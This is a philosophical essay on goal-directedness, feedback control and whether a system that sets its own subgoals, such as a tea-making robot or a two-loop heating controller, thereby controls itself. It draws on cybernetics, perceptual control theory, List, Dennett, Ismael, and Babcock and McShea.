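# Self-set subgoals, self-control and the origin of goals

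## Goals, subgoals and feedback control

A person tells a household robot to make tea. The robot finds the table covered with dirty plates and clears it before putting the kettle on. Nobody asked it to clear the table; it did so on its own because it needed somewhere to set down the cups. Who controls the clearing?

One might say the robot is in charge of clearing the plates, since it picked the job and steers every movement of its arm. But the person who ordered tea seems to be in charge of the clearing too, since no plate would have moved without the order. This disagreement belongs to the theory of goal-directed systems, which philosophers, biologists and engineers all study, and it reaches well beyond robots. Animals, employees and guided missiles all pursue goals that came at least partly from elsewhere, and some of them set further goals along the way.

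### Persistence and plasticity

A goal-directed system tends towards some state from many starting points, which philosophers call plasticity, and returns to its course after a disturbance, which they call persistence. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo finds the target ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. If a noisy pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone.

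William James drew the contrast behind these terms earlier, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in between for as long as it stays there, whereas Romeo climbs a wall built between him and Juliet. Romeo has a fixed end and will take any path that gets him there, while the filings follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on luck.

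Persistence and plasticity, the two signs of goal-directedness, both come in degrees. Lee and McShea measure persistence as how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards its goal after a disturbance displaces it. They measure plasticity by how quickly the system's path to the goal lengthens as its starting point gets further away, compared with a system that goes straight there. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that the two properties are partly independent. They don't set a score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

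Whether a falling rock is goal-directed is disputed. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, count it as minimally goal-directed because gravity directs it towards an end. The conventional view excludes it because it only obeys a simple law of nature. Nagel, the philosopher who did most to establish the two signs of goal-directedness, feared that a definition broad enough to include such cases would fit nearly every process and so distinguish nothing.

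A marble in a bowl is a harder case than the rock because it clearly passes both tests. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it returns there if nudged. Nagel tried to exclude it by adding a condition on the variables that govern the system. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, examines six versions of this condition and finds fault with each. His counterexample to a version requiring two independent variables is a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. For a version requiring two independent restoring forces, he uses a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Bedau thinks the marble fails to be goal-directed because its return to the bottom does nothing any good. If the same marble and bowl served as an organ of balance inside an animal, they would be part of a goal-directed system, even though their physics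 would be unchanged.

Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, uses a different criterion. A goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise last, such as warmth in a house in winter, whereas a marble settles without doing any work. This test is useful, but it probably fails to exclude one of Bedau's more elaborate pendulums, which runs on an electromagnet with its own generator. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that there is a definite property to find. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed that goal-directedness is objective, but observers may be projecting goals onto nature. Although these questions remain unsettled, a thermostat that keeps a house warm for its residents counts as goal-directed for Lee and McShea and for Principia Cybernetica, and it has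 the usefulness that Bedau requires.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat also shows how a machine can have persistence and plasticity without anything mysterious inside it. In a worked example from Hanover College's *PSY/CS330 Human Factors* (2001), a set of lecture slides, the dial stands at 72 °F. That setting is the reference value, the value with which the controller compares its measurement. The loop runs like this:

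1. A thermometer on the wall measures the air and reads 65 °F.
2. A comparator subtracts the reading from the reference value. The error is 72 − 65 = 7 degrees, so the room is too cold.
3. Because the error is positive, the furnace switches on and hot air blows out of the vents.
4. The thermometer measures again. When it reads 73 °F, as on the next Hanover College slide, the error is 72 − 73 = −1, and the furnace switches off. The room then cools until the error turns positive and the furnace starts again.

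When somebody opens a window, the draught lowers the thermostat's reading and the furnace runs for longer, so the thermostat doesn't need a sensor for windows. The same loop, which engineers call a closed loop, handles a cold night or a house full of guests. A heater on a timer runs from six until eight however warm the room is. Engineers call this an open loop because nothing about the room feeds back into what the heater does.

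The loop matters to philosophy because it explains how a goal, which lies in the future, can seem to steer what happens now. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that the margin of error between a system's present state and its goal controls purposeful behaviour. That margin exists in the present, so the future does not have to act on the present. They called the mechanism negative feedback because the signal restrains movements that would otherwise overshoot. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the path of enemy aircraft. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes it as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

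Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished the purpose of a machine's maker or user from any purpose in the machine's own working. A clockmaker has a purpose, but the clock's movement isn't directed toward any particular final state. A marksman may use a gun for a purpose, but the gun can also be fired at random. But they classed the target-seeking torpedo as "intrinsically purposeful" because, although people design and launch it, the torpedo corrects its own errors.

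They thought the account also applied to bodies, and supported this with a medical analogy. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback fails in the same way, with each correction overshooting further than the last. The parallel is striking, but the paper reports no measurements to support it.

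Not everyone accepts that feedback makes behaviour purposeful. According to Okasha, Mayr held that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise, and that the process essentially depends on an inner programme that starts and guides it. Lee and McShea recount another objection, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959. People have searched for the Holy Grail, and their behaviour was purposeful even though they could not receive feedback from something that does not exist.

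Part of a reply to Scheffler may come from the thermostat. There is no 72-degree air in a cold room either, but the thermostat still works because it needs only a stored reference value and a reading of the room's temperature. The Grail-seeker has no reading of his distance from the Grail, but he can check whether he has reached the next chapel on his list. He can therefore use feedback to control each leg of the search, even though he gets none on the search as a whole.

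### Final goals and subgoals

Reaching the next chapel is a subgoal, a goal that the seeker adopts because it helps him reach another. A final goal is one that a system does not pursue in order to reach another of its own goals. Principia Cybernetica makes much the same distinction for living things, treating survival as the primary goal and keeping warm or finding food as subsidiary to it. The robot's final goal is to make tea. Clearing the table is a subgoal, and it has subgoals of its own, such as finding out where the plates go.

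A goal can be final wherever it came from. The robot received the goal of making tea from someone else a minute ago, but it pursues the tea for no further goal of its own. A goal's content doesn't make it final either. If the person wants tea in order to stay awake for an evening's work, the same outcome, a cup of tea on the table, is a final goal for the robot and a subgoal for the person. The status can also change within one system. Clearing the table is a subgoal for the robot today, but it will be the robot's final goal tomorrow if that is tomorrow's only instruction.

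A subgoal can have its own feedback loop. The robot compares its camera's view of the table with an empty table, removes a plate and looks again. If a child puts down a sticky cup halfway through, the robot removes that too. It would also have cleared the table if the plates had been at the other end. The clearing is therefore goal-directed by both of the usual signs, and the empty table is its reference value, as 72 °F is for the thermostat. However, the robot set this reference value itself, whereas a resident set the thermostat's.

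### Three questions about control

Control is, roughly, the ability to reliably bring something into the states one aims for. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define it as maintaining a goal by actively compensating for disturbances. Neither definition is enough to determine who is in control of the clearing, because that could mean who runs the feedback loop, who set the goal, or who can change the goal now.

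Running the loop means measuring, comparing and acting. The robot does all three for the plates. If an operator in another building watched through the camera and moved the arm by remote control, the operator would be running the loop and the robot would only be a tool. Even in simple devices, it can be hard to tell which part is in control. People usually say the switch on the wall controls the boiler, but *The purpose of cybernetics* (2024) raises the question of what makes the switch turn on and off. The boiler does, because its heat reaches the sensor. It seems safer to say that the whole circuit is in control than to pick any one part.

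The person who set a goal is not always the person who can now change it. For example, a landlord may set a thermostat's target temperature, lock the thermostat in a box and lose the key, after which he can no more change that goal than his tenants can. In other cases the same person set the goal and can change it, which is perhaps why everyday talk about control seldom distinguishes setting a goal from being able to change it.

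| Case | Who or what runs the loop | Who set the goal | Who can change the goal now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat at 72 °F | The thermostat and furnace | The resident | The resident |
| Homing torpedo with no link to the crew after launch | The torpedo | Its designers and crew | Nobody |
| Robot making tea | The robot | The person who gave the order | That person |
| Robot clearing the table | The robot | The robot, in order to make tea | The robot, or the person by calling it off |

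The contentious entry is the one that lists the robot as having set the goal of clearing. Nobody else chose the clearing, but the robot chose it to serve a goal that came from the person, and people disagree about whether that makes the choice any less the robot's own.

If the robot does control the clearing, it has self-control in one sense, because it controls its own behaviour using goals it sets. In everyday speech, self-control usually means willpower, such as the strength to turn down a second slice of cake. Willpower presupposes a conflict between what a person wants now and what she thinks better, but a system with no temptations can still steer itself. A person can also fail at willpower while controlling her own behaviour. Someone who gives in and eats the cake still guides the fork, and nobody else told her to pick it up. Babcock and McShea use "self-control" in a sense close to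 the first when they describe a common view that organisms have a special causal power over themselves.

There are two views of what this kind of self-control requires. On the origin view, where a system's goals came from determines where control over it lies. Principia Cybernetica uses this reasoning to argue that thermostats and automatic pilots are not autonomous, since designers built their primary goals into them. On the present-structure view, self-control depends only on how the system is organised now.

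## The argument from self-set subgoals to self-control

The case for saying that the tea-making robot controls itself has five steps:

1. To control something is to set goals for it and reliably achieve them.
2. The system sets subgoals and steers its behaviour by them.
3. Setting a subgoal is setting a goal in the sense of step 1.
4. What sets the subgoals and what they steer are the same system.
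5. An outside source of the final goal does not cancel this control.

So the system controls itself.

Steps 1 to 4 already entail the conclusion. Step 5 answers the objection that the person who ordered the tea has all the control, leaving none for the robot. Anyone who makes this objection must also disagree with step 1, which defines control without mentioning where goals come from. If a goal's source can cancel control, that definition is incomplete.

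The argument also has a gap. The robot's subgoal, an empty table, is a state of the table, so it most directly shows that the robot controls the table. Showing that the robot controls itself requires subgoals about the robot, such as standing next to the table or closing its gripper around a plate. A robot that clears tables will have many of these, so the gap is easy to fill, but they are more modest than the subgoal that made the robot seem self-controlling.

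Step 4 depends on what counts as one system. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) even gives a formal definition of control under which no device can control itself. Suppose for now that the robot's planner, camera and arm make up one system.

### Two definitions of control

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A driver controls a car because she can make it turn, stop or speed up as she likes. Her passenger may like where the car is going, but he doesn't control it, because it would have gone the same way even if he had wanted to go somewhere else. The driver can't make the car fly, but she still controls it, because flying isn't one of a car's normal states.

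Dennett's definition of control becomes a definition of self-control when the controller and the controlled are the same system. The robot controls itself if it can drive itself into whichever of its normal states it wants. It has this ability, since it can roll to the table, reach for a plate or stay where it is. Its wants, if it can be said to have any, are narrower than its abilities. It could spend the afternoon spinning round in the garden, but it would never aim to, because spinning doesn't help to make tea. Dennett's definition doesn't require the wants to be wide-ranging or to have a particular origin, which suits step 5.

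Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, put more weight on the setting of goals. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Each qualification excludes something:

- Travelling faster than light isn't plausibly attainable.
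- Somebody might win the lottery without cheating, but not reliably.
- The sun rises every day, as people want it to, but it would do so whatever they did, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise.

How reliable something must be depends on the context. An engineer might want a machine to work 95% of the time, while a traveller might only aim to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. The robot's clearing of the plates is reliable enough by any ordinary standard. The robot can move the plates, they wouldn't have moved by themselves, and it would succeed again tomorrow.

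Chin and colleagues think a controller also needs a working feedback loop and enough capacity to deal with disturbances. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this capacity requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard can't control the room's temperature during one, however good its thermostat is. Likewise, a robot that can lift cups but not casserole dishes stops controlling the table when someone leaves a casserole dish on it.

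An important difference for the argument is that Dennett's definition always includes a B, something that A controls, while Chin and colleagues deliberately leave B out. They are writing about whether people could lose control because of AI, and they think control is mostly about whether people can do what they want. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest, so power over his fields isn't enough. Step 1 combines the two definitions by taking the setting and achieving of goals from Chin and colleagues and the thing controlled from Dennett. But being in control is not the same as being in control of oneself. Even if the robot were very good at setting and achieving goals about plates, whether it controls itself would still be an open question.

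### What sets a goal and what achieves it

Chin and colleagues use the word "entity" for whatever sets a goal and "system" for whatever the entity uses to achieve it. If a person wants an office to stay within 2 °C of 20 °C, she is the entity, and the heater and thermostat are her system. The same thing can be both, so the distinction doesn't rule out self-control. A teacher who sets goals for a class is also part of the system for achieving them, because the results depend on her own beliefs and habits. The United States gave itself the goal of putting a man on the Moon, and up to 400,000 people worked on it.

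The thermostat doesn't qualify because it is only a system. Chin and colleagues conclude that it doesn't set its own goals, since a person outside it chose the temperature range. An entity must be an actor that can set goals. It can be biological, mechanical or social, and it needn't be conscious. For example, a company can count as wanting profits. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI as an entity if it shows "sufficient goal-directed behaviours", and they expect the more autonomous AI agents to do so.

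Persistence and plasticity alone can't be sufficient, because a thermostat has both. Chin and colleagues write that entities can also exhibit choice and express desires, which a thermostat doesn't do. But they also let observers infer a goal from behaviour. They suggest, for example, that mathematics as a field aims to discover truths, even though the field never explicitly set itself that goal. An observer could infer a goal from a thermostat's behaviour just as easily, so their definition seems to need something more to distinguish a thermostat from an entity.

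### A heating controller that sets a subgoal

The trouble gets worse with a slightly more complicated heating system. Suppose a house has hot-water radiators and a controller with two feedback loops. The occupant wants the room at 20 °C. The outer loop measures 18 °C and calculates how hot the radiator water should be:

water temperature = 40 + 5 × (20 − 18) = 50 °C

The inner loop takes 50 °C as its reference value. If the water is at 43 °C, the inner loop fires the burner until the water reaches 50 °C. As the room warms, the outer loop lowers the water target to 45 °C when the room reaches 19 °C and to 40 °C when it reaches 20 °C. If somebody opens a window and the room drops to 17 °C, the outer loop raises the target to 55 °C.

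Nobody chose 50 °C for the radiator water. The occupant has probably never thought about its temperature, and the engineer who put the 40 and the 5 into the formula didn't know how cold the room would be today. The controller set this target because hot water helps to warm the room, so the target is a subgoal in the ordinary sense. The controller reliably achieves it, and both loops are in the same box. In one respect the controller fits the argument better than the robot, because its subgoal is about the workings of the heating system itself, whereas the robot's is about a table. If step 5 is right, the controller controls itself even though the 20 °C came from the occupant, but few people would say that of it.

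The occupant was in control all along, but that is no reason to reject step 5, because the controller was in control too. TsviBT (2022), writing on the Alignment Forum, calls it transmission when X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The occupant controls the room by controlling how the heating controls it, much as a captain controls a ship by giving orders to the person at the wheel, who still steers. Y can therefore still control Z when X controls Z through it. Whether Y also controls itself is a separate question, and there are three ways to respond.

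### Self-control by degrees

One could accept the result and say that the heating controller controls itself a little. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so perhaps self-control does too, with the controller near the bottom, the robot somewhat higher and people higher still. Dennett would probably have some sympathy with this, since he told Cashin-Garbutt in *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* that free will has to do with control and that there are many degrees of autonomy.

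The variety of a system's subgoals is a better candidate for what moves it up the scale than the number of its loops. The heating can only set a water temperature, whereas the robot might clear a table, look for a tray or wash a cup. An engineer could add a third loop to the heating, so that the water loop sets a position for the gas valve and a motor moves the valve there. The controller would then have two subgoals instead of one, but it wouldn't seem any more in charge of itself. Even if variety is the measure, a scale on which everything with two loops gets a score is too broad to be very informative, which was Nagel's worry about loose definitions of goal-directedness.

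List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also thinks that judgments of free will come in degrees, but he gives the scale a floor. On his account a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Those states are what make the difference to what it does.

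Systems can meet each condition to different degrees. However, List thinks we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as an agent that makes choices gives a clearly better explanation of its behavior. A thermostat's behavior is easy to explain without mentioning choices, so by this test it has no free will at all.

### Choosing and resetting goals

List's minimum standard suggests a stricter requirement for self-control, perhaps that a system must choose its subgoals from among alternatives and be able to reset them when they stop making sense. The heating controller gets its subgoal by putting a room temperature into a formula, without comparing 50 °C with 45 °C or 55 °C.

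A chess computer is harder to dismiss than the heating controller. It considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best on an objective function, which looks like choosing. List replies that one can also describe the computer as a mechanism with a rule that takes each board position to the next, and that this description seems to explain it equally well. He grants that someone could object that the computer is still choosing if nobody can state the rule without using the objective function. This objection doesn't apply to the heating controller, because its rule is one line of arithmetic that involves no options.

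The heating does fairly well on List's condition of causal control. He counts a mental state as the difference-making cause of an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would have happened with it in other similar circumstances. The controller's subgoal makes this sort of difference to the burner. With the water at 43 °C, the burner wouldn't have fired if the subgoal had been 40 °C. With a subgoal of 50 °C, it would fire on any similar day. But the controller lacks agency and alternatives.

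Suppose the robot's planner compares three options (clearing the table, carrying the tea on a tray and putting the cups on the windowsill) and chooses to clear the table. Someone might object that the robot's program determined this result just as surely as the formula determined 50 °C. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the system. Only one next step may be possible given the exact state of every circuit in the robot, but several are possible given only the facts that matter for the task, such as that somebody wants tea, the table is full and there is a tray in the cupboard. List thinks the broader description is the relevant one if it best explains what the robot does. It may not do so for a simple robot. If the planner just takes the three options from a lookup table, the robot is more or less equivalent to a chess computer.

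This seems to make self-control depend on how good other people are at explaining behaviour. A patient engineer might be able to explain what the robot does without mentioning choice, while its owner can't, and it would be odd if the robot controlled itself for one of them and not for the other. List tries to avoid this by treating a good explanation as evidence that agency is really there, just as the success of gravity in explaining how things move is evidence that gravity exists. That seems right, but it works better for people, whose behaviour nobody can explain for long without mentioning their choices, than for a household robot that is a borderline case.

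The ability to reset goals is easier to test. Chin and colleagues treat it as part of being in control, because some goals will inevitably fail. An applicant who doesn't get a job can apply for others, and after a while may give up the search and take early retirement. The heating controller recalculates its water temperature all day, but it can't give up on hot water as a means. If someone switches the radiators off at the wall, it will keep heating water to 50 °C. A robot that finds the plates stuck to the table and fetches a tray instead can switch to another means, which the heating controller can't do. Whether the robot must also be able to give up on tea is a harder question, because it concerns final goals.

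### Whether setting a subgoal counts as setting a goal

Someone could instead deny step 3. On this view the heating controller never set a goal, because it only worked out what the occupant's goal required. A shop assistant who adds 20% tax to a price arrives at a number that nobody gave her, but she hasn't set the tax. Chin and colleagues similarly hold that a delivery truck's brakes and transmission have subgoals that the driver who relies on them didn't set. They also describe how a computer program can start smaller processes to achieve its subgoals, and treat this as a system acting on its own subsystems. The heating's outer loop, which gives the inner loop its target, fits that description well.

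Setting a subgoal does sometimes count as setting a goal. The truck driver's goals also derive from somebody else's, since the company wants its parcels delivered on time and tells him which route to take. Chin and colleagues still count him as an entity that sets goals about how to drive the route and deliver the parcels. They also think that a person who decides to prepare a CV because they want a job has set a goal. So adopting a subgoal counts as setting a goal when a truck driver does it but not when a heating controller does, seemingly because the driver was already an entity.

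This is a more serious problem for the argument than the heating example alone. The argument is meant to get from subgoals to self-control. If setting a subgoal counts only when an entity does it, we have to show that the robot is an entity before we can use step 3, and we can't show that by pointing to the robot's subgoals.

The obvious way to repair step 3 is to borrow from the stricter requirement. Setting a subgoal would then count as setting a goal if the system chose the subgoal from among alternatives and can drop it when it stops helping. The truck driver passes this test and the heating fails it. The robot passes if its planner compares the table with the tray, and if List is right that a deterministic program can leave it with alternatives. This repair probably gives the best version of the argument, although the argument no longer holds for every system that sets subgoals.

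### Powers's hierarchy of loops

The two-loop controller closely resembles the model of animals and people in perceptual control theory. William T. Powers began applying control engineering to living things in the 1950s, and in 1960 he and two colleagues published the first version of what became this theory. It treats an organism as a hierarchy of feedback loops in which higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. When a woman reaches for a cup, for example, one loop detects that she isn't holding it and sets a position for her hand. The hand loop then sets angles for her elbow and shoulder, and the joint loops set the tension in her muscles.

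The theory is called perceptual because a loop controls what it senses. If a candle burns next to a thermostat, the thermostat keeps its own sensor at the right temperature while the rest of the room goes cold. Powers thought that organisms likewise vary their behaviour to control their perceptions. This is a problem for anyone who defines self-control as control of one's own behaviour, because on Powers's account behaviour is the means of control and not the thing controlled. The hierarchy makes the problem less serious. The woman can see and feel where her hand is, so one of her loops does control its position, using a reference value from another of her loops.

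Powers applied the thermostat's subtraction, reference value minus measurement, to a task in which a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target. The perception is the cursor's position minus the target's, and the reference value is zero. If the cursor is 3 cm below the target, the perception is −3 and the error is 0 − (−3) = 3. The model moves the cursor upwards at a speed of *G* × 3, where *G* is a constant chosen to match the person's quickness, then recalculates the error. When the model included a short delay for the person's reactions, its cursor stayed within 4% of the range of the person's cursor.

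That is an impressive fit for such a small model, but it is evidence for one loop, not a hierarchy. It also doesn't show who set the reference value. The experimenter asked the person to keep the cursor on the target, and she agreed, though she could presumably have stopped.

In Powers's theory, a lower loop's reference value is typically a weighted sum of the errors in the loops above it. The heating formula has much the same form, since it multiplies the room's error of 2 °C by 5 and adds a constant. The arrangement of the loops therefore can't distinguish a person from a central heating system. For Powers, they differ in where the reference values are held. A user sets a thermostat's reference value and can read it off the dial. An organism's reference values are inside it, so a researcher who wants to know what an animal is controlling has to disturb something gently and watch whether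 the animal acts to cancel the disturbance.

In a discussion of the theory in Closed Loop, one speaker remarks that he can control a hammer perfectly because it has no wants of its own. He adds that if a company will accept only one kind of behaviour from him, and he doesn't want to behave that way, there will be conflict. The heating is more like the hammer, because it lets the house go cold without opposition when the occupant turns the dial from 20 °C to 12 °C. The robot is also like the hammer if it puts down the plates as soon as somebody tells it to forget about the tea. An employee might stop just as promptly, but she could have refused.

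But an organism can hold a reference value without having chosen it. Nobody chose to have a body temperature of about 37 °C, for example. In Powers's hierarchy the values at the top are presumably innate, and evolution, development and learning shape the connections below them. If an organism still controls itself, that must be because of how it works now, as the present-structure view claims.

### Where the origin view attacks

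Defenders of the origin view can accept steps 1, 2 and 4. They dispute step 3, arguing that a subgoal is only the final goal worked out in more detail. The 50 °C target is the occupant's 20 °C target worked out for the water, and the goal of an empty table is the person's order for tea worked out for the plates. On this view the robot has not set a goal in the sense that control requires, even if it considered the tray first.

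They attack step 5 by arguing that control stays with the source of the final goal even if the robot sets its own subgoals. This argument can't require a system to have controlled everything that made it what it is. List points out that nobody meets that standard, and that judges don't apply it when they hold people responsible. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) likewise insists that causing something is different from controlling it. But the occupant with her hand on the dial is more than a cause in the controller's past. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, describes robots as collaborating with people who "initiate, supervise, and manage" what they do. Only initiating concerns where a goal came from, while supervising and managing continue as long as the robot is working.

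The repaired version of step 3 helps against only one of these attacks. If the robot chooses its subgoals and can drop them, it is harder to argue that the robot merely worked out what the order for tea required. The repair does not defend step 5, because a robot could choose among a hundred ways of making tea and still be serving a goal that somebody else gave it.

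## What counts as the system itself

Step 4 of the argument treats the robot's planner, camera and arm as one system. When the planner chooses to clear the table and the arm picks up the plates, the robot therefore counts as controlling itself. One could instead say that the planner controls the arm and that nothing controls itself. Treating the parts as one system needs a reason, because a driver and her car also work closely together, and most people would count them as two things.

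### Ismael's ship

The philosopher Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, distinguishes two ways in which many parts can act together. A self-governing system gathers information from its parts into a model of itself and its surroundings, and uses that model to direct the parts. In a self-organizing system, order arises because each part responds to whatever is next to it, without any central model. Her main example of self-governance is a ship, by which she means the vessel together with its crew and instruments. It steers in a cycle:

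1. The crew take sightings and read the instruments.
2. They turn the readings into a position and mark it on a map.
3. The officers, or a computer, compare that position with the destination.
4. They choose a course.
5. They send out commands, and the crew set the sails and the rudder.
6. The ship moves, so the next readings are different, and the cycle starts again.

No sailor needs to know where the ship is going, and no single officer needs to know the whole plan. The information comes together only on the map, which Ismael calls the functional centre of the ship. The map can be a sheet on a table or data spread over several computers.

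Because each command affects the next readings, the map and the ship influence each other continually. Ismael imagines shortening the cycle until it has no separate stages. If *m* is the state of the map and *s* the state of the ship, their rates of change then have this form:

d*m*/d*t* = *f*(*m*, *s*)  and  d*s*/d*t* = *g*(*s*, *m*)

The equations for the ship and the map each contain the other's variable, so no one can work out what either will do while ignoring the other. Two pendulums on one wall behave like this when the vibrations of each disturb the other. Ismael concludes that parts coupled in this way are effectively inseparable, which is why she calls the ship's steering self-governance.

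A termite colony also builds elaborate structures, stores food and sends out foraging parties, but each termite only responds in a fixed way to its immediate surroundings. Slime moulds show how such responses can produce a structure. When food runs short, the cells give off a chemical that makes their neighbours give off more of it. The cells all move towards the highest concentration, where they form a stalk with a cap. The concentration carries information about where the other cells are, so the state of the whole affects the parts. But it acts on each cell directly and always in the same way, whereas the ship's readings first have to be combined on the map with stored information and a destination.

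This difference shows in behaviour. A ship with a harbour to the east will sail with a west wind, but if it overshoots the harbour, it must turn and sail back against the same wind. Its response to the wind changes as soon as its position on the map does. Conditioning can also change how a system responds, but Ismael points out that it takes sustained exposure, which is too slow for anything that moves freely.

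The two-loop heating controller is not self-governing by this standard, because it always does the same thing at the same two temperatures. The tea-making robot is self-governing if it keeps a floor plan with its own position marked and uses it to plan its route. So is a missile that navigates by GPS, one of Ismael's examples. She writes that self-governing systems form goals, but a missile presumably plans only its route, since somebody else picked the target. Her distinction therefore supports step 4 without requiring a system to choose its final goal.

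### Whether there is a controller at all

*Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006) quotes Dennett and Nicholas Humphrey, who claim that most systems that seem to have central controllers don't have them, although it is useful to describe them as if they did. They give termites as an example, and they think human selves are similar fictions. In their account, the brain has many subsystems doing their own jobs, and it also produces a running story about an "I" who is in charge. Dennett also denies that there is any principled line between things that literally have goals and things that we merely find it convenient to describe that way. If he is right, step 4 is more a fact about our descriptions than about the robot.

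Ismael replies by comparing three arrangements. In the termite colony, information goes straight from the senses to the limbs. On the ship, information goes onto a map, and deliberation using the map produces commands that move the ship. On Dennett's view, as she reads him, people have a map and deliberate, but the resulting commands don't move anything. She finds this implausible because self-models take a lot of resources, and evolution rarely preserves such demanding structures if they have no function.

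This argument is suggestive, but a self-model might be useful for another reason, such as helping people explain themselves to each other. The reply is more secure for machines, because an engineer can disconnect the self-model and see what happens. If a robot finds the kitchen just as well after she deletes its floor plan, it wasn't using the plan to navigate. Ismael also admits that Dennett isn't consistent on this point, since elsewhere he calls the machinery behind the inner story a control centre.

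Self-governance also makes a practical difference that is hard to explain if central control is only a figure of speech. A legislature that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets can order the head office to stop, and the company will make its shops comply, but nobody can redirect a termite colony by instructing a single termite.

Even if the map really does steer the ship, one could object that this is one thing controlling another, not the ship controlling itself. Ismael answers with the example of the US Supreme Court. The justices argue and a spokesperson announces the result, but the decision belongs to the court, not to any single justice or the spokesperson. In the same way, the planner's choice belongs to the robot because the planner combines information from all the parts and its commands direct them all. The comparison is helpful, but a court has rules about who may speak for it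 and a robot doesn't, so whether a choice belongs to the robot depends almost entirely on how its parts are coupled.

### Coupling and the kitchen table

Ismael holds that coupling must continue for as long as the system runs. A clockmaker builds a clock and leaves it to tick, so the two are easy to separate, and we can call the clock self-governed or governed from outside, whichever is convenient. The person who orders tea from the robot and leaves the room is much like the clockmaker. If she stays and corrects each of the robot's movements, she and the robot are coupled.

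The kitchen table passes this test too, because the positions of the plates affect what the robot does and the robot affects the positions of the plates. A thermostat and a house affect each other in the same way, and *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) allows that together they "control themselves" with respect to temperature, though they don't build themselves. If continuing coupling were enough to make two things one system, every feedback controller would be part of the same system as whatever it controls, and all feedback control would be self-control.

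The ship's map marks the ship separately from the sea around it, and we could use a similar distinction to narrow the boundary. The robot's model can distinguish the robot's arm, which moves as the planner directs, from the plates, which stay put until something pushes them. We could then count a coupled part as part of the robot only if the model marks it as the robot's own and it responds directly to the robot's commands. This includes the arm and excludes the table. Some cases remain unclear, such as an experienced driver who feels the car's bumper almost as part of her body, but step 4 doesn't need a sharp answer for every case.

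### Guidance from inside and outside

Babcock and McShea draw a system's boundary according to where its guidance comes from. They hold that something larger, which they call a field, surrounds and directs anything goal-directed. A dung beetle, for example, hurries its ball of dung away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it. The beetle uses polarised light in the sky to keep a straight course, and beetles can't find their way when head shields block their view of the sky. The beetle needs its nerves and legs, but Babcock and McShea argue that these don't contain the information about which way leads away from the pile.

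If all direction comes from a surrounding field, it is hard to see how anything could direct itself. They answer that an organism also has fields inside it. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out however hard she swims against it. The other swims out to escape noisy children. The current is outside the first swimmer, while the second swimmer's wish for quiet is, on their account, a large pattern of activity in her brain that directs the smaller motor centres within it. The second swimmer is an agent in moving away from the shore because the guiding field is part of her. They acknowledge that the noise comes from outside, but it moves her only through what she wants.

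A system has more agency in this sense when more of its guidance happens inside it, through more levels of fields and parts, so a beetle has more than a bacterium. Even a hurricane has a little, because its rotation directs the eye that forms within it. A bacterium that wanders at random will eventually starve, but it has more agency than one that follows a trail of food, because nothing outside is directing it.

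Babcock and McShea embrace that result, but it means their "control of the self by the self" is not the self-control of the five-step argument. A bacterium wandering at random isn't reliably achieving anything. They also use a weaker definition of control, which Dennett attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner: A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. By that definition, a room controls its thermostat. Their account is more useful for locating guidance than for deciding whether a system controls itself.

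Designed systems are a good test of Babcock and McShea's account. Suppose an engineer lays a magnetic strip on a warehouse floor for a cart to follow. The guidance is outside the cart, so on their account the cart has little agency. The engineer then removes the strip and stores the same route in the cart's memory. The cart now uses a camera to work out its position and returns to the route when someone bumps into it. On the same account, it seems to have gained agency, even though the engineer chose the route both times.

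One might object that a stored route isn't a field, because fields in this account are physically larger than what they guide, whereas the route takes up a tiny part of a chip and guides a heavy cart. If the nesting has to be spatial, moving the route from the floor to the chip may not have made the cart any more of an agent. But size would be a strange reason to deny the cart agency, since a bigger memory chip would hardly make it more of an agent. If the stored route does count as a field, then agency on this account depends on where the guidance is now, regardless of who put it there. Defenders of the present-structure view will welcome this, while defenders of the origin view will say that the engineer is as much in charge as when the strip was on the floor.

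### Ashby on machines that change their own rules

Some people want a self-controlling system to be able to change how it works, as well as steer by its own subgoals. Ross Ashby, whom *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) credits with coining the term "self-organizing system", seems to have argued both sides of whether a machine can do this. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he challenged the common view that a deterministic machine cannot reorganise itself. But in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that strictly speaking no machine can. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook on his work, both papers use "organization" to mean the rule that determines a system's next state from its present one.

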